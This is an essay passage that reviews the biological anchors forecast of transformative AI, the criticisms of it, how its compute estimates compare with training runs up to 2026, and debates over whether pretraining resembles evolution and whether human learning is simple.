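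The figure of 10⁴¹ has held up fairly well as an estimate of how many operations nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) estimated the same quantity from energy use and put the upper limit at between 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. The 10⁴¹ figure is less reliable as an upper limit on the computation engineers would need, because it omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment and assumes that intelligence did not evolve on Earth through unusual luck.

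A more basic objection to the genome anchor is that the genome is more like the program that trains a network than like the trained network itself. One commenter on Cotra's report guessed that engineers might need 10 to 100 training runs, each as long as a human childhood and youth, to get such a program right. By Cotra's figures, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, so those runs would take only 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

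Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation AI needs depends on how much people know about building it. Nobody knows how the two are related, so we can't use a graph of computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

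Defenders replied that the report gives a soft upper limit. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted in a 2022 summary that training one huge model is an unusually brute-force method. If someone finds a more efficient method, AI will arrive sooner. This reply is good if the brute-force method works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a brain-sized model built and trained like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's.

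### How the forecast turned out

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had decided that AI would only need to automate AI research to be transformative, since the improved AI could then do the rest. That made it less important for the first such systems to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and long training horizons therefore seemed less necessary. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

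A larger error was underestimating how fast training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with what happened between 2020 and 2025. She expected effective computation, which counts both extra computing and better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecast for spending and chip prices was close, but she expected better methods to add about 30 per cent a year, and they added about 200 per cent. She had based the 30 per cent figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

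A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If growth were steady, the number of years from 2020 until effective computation reached an anchor would be

log(anchor ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Anchor | Weight | Median operations | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
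| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. The later dates in the last column are doubtful because spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long.

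By this measure, AI has overtaken only the lifetime anchor. Google's PaLM model used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, more than the 10²⁴ of a human lifetime, even without counting better methods. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the computing used in the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, as it did between 2020 and 2025, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. AI has not yet changed the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is some evidence that the lifetime anchor was too low.

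The higher anchors look too high for a different reason. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that AI models were close to handling tasks that take a person a day. By the end of the year, the strongest models could do research-level mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Astral Codex Ten concludes that such progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models could already do tasks lasting seconds without transforming the world.

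That conclusion is doubtful, because Cotra's horizon describes how long training must wait for feedback, not the length of the tasks the trained model can do. Models get most of their data from predicting the next fragment of text, which gives almost immediate feedback, and then practise on longer tasks. Their success at day-long work suggests that such abilities don't require billions of examples that each last for years. Most of the genome anchor's 3 × 10³³ operations come from assuming that they do.

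Training runs still use far less computation than the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra estimates that animals together perform about 10²⁵ operations every second, so training Grok 4 used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Engineers therefore seem to need far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations to produce many of the abilities that evolution produced. The comparison favors engineers, though, because they trained their models on text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution.

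Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than the 2050s. The new method he thought it might need has not appeared, and models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond the level at which he expected them to stall. Engineers did add other kinds of training, so his exact prediction remains untested. Newer forecasts mostly start from AI's own record. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much computation it will take to automate coding.

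### Does pretraining replace evolution?

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that it is a "crappy evolution". Engineers can't rerun the evolution that prepares an animal's brain before birth, so they have a model imitate human writing until it knows enough to learn in other ways.

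Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold a brain's connections. On this view, evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model both memorises facts and picks up general procedures, such as working out a pattern from a few examples. He thinks the facts may even hinder the model, and hopes engineers can separate out a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters. That figure is close to the genome anchor's 750 million, although he did not derive it from biology. At one byte per parameter, a core that size would still hold over ten times as much information as selection seems to have put into the whole human genome.

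Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution could explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from fairly few examples, and evolution had no time to prepare us for those. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, not just more inherited knowledge. He also thinks emotions help us judge how well we are doing long before we get a final result.

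The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone put more weight on rewards in an interview with Patel in December 2025. Most AI training uses a few simple measures of success. Marblestone thinks evolution gave the brain many specific ones, which apply to different regions at different ages. In his view, they direct a fairly general learning system towards what matters. For example, an inborn circuit might make a baby flinch at anything that scuttles, and the cortex could then learn to predict the flinch from the word "spider".

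The size of the genome strongly supports Patel's objection to Karpathy. It doesn't help us choose between Sutskever and Marblestone, because a better learning rule and a long list of rewards would both fit easily in it. If each reward took one line of code, a thousand would take about 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of what the genome seems to hold. Marblestone has direct evidence that inborn rewards exist, such as the rats that rushed to a lever as soon as they craved salt. Sutskever's examples are harder to explain by rewards alone, since no ancestor had an inborn reward for writing good programs. But rewards for curiosity and for learning from other people could help with almost any subject, so both explanations may be partly right.

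### Simple learning rules and human minds

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small chatbot from start to finish. The code takes up about 330 kilobytes, and the chatbot's 560 million parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Kimi K2, released the same year by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte. Training programs also rely on large software libraries, and the leading labs' own code is certainly longer than Karpathy's. Even so, a program of modest size can produce a system that solves problems in many domains if it has enough data and computing power.

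This is good evidence that general intelligence can have a short specification. It is much weaker evidence that human intelligence is simple, because a machine can have the same ability but work differently, as a pocket calculator multiplies differently from a child. Language models also learn from what people have written. If the human mind consists of a hundred specialised mechanisms, human writing reflects all of them, and a single learning rule could imitate the results without having any of the mechanisms built in.

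The amounts of data involved suggest that the routes are different. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and Kimi K2 trained on about 50 times as much text. A child becomes fluent with a tiny fraction of one lifetime's worth. Something the child inherits must make up the difference, whether a better learning rule, richer rewards or inborn expectations.

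Progress in AI also gives only limited support to the idea that humans are apes with more neurons. Larger models have repeatedly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, so a larger brain plausibly could too. But Grok 4's training took thousands of times as much computation as GPT-3's, while humans have only about three times as many neurons as gorillas. By Cotra's formula, tripling both a network's parameters and the operations it performs would multiply the training computation it needs by about seven. An increase of that size has usually improved AI models noticeably, but by much less than the difference between a gorilla and a person who can learn calculus.

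Nobody has yet built a model that learns from roughly what one child sees and hears and reaches an adult's abilities. Such a model would give the simple view much better support.
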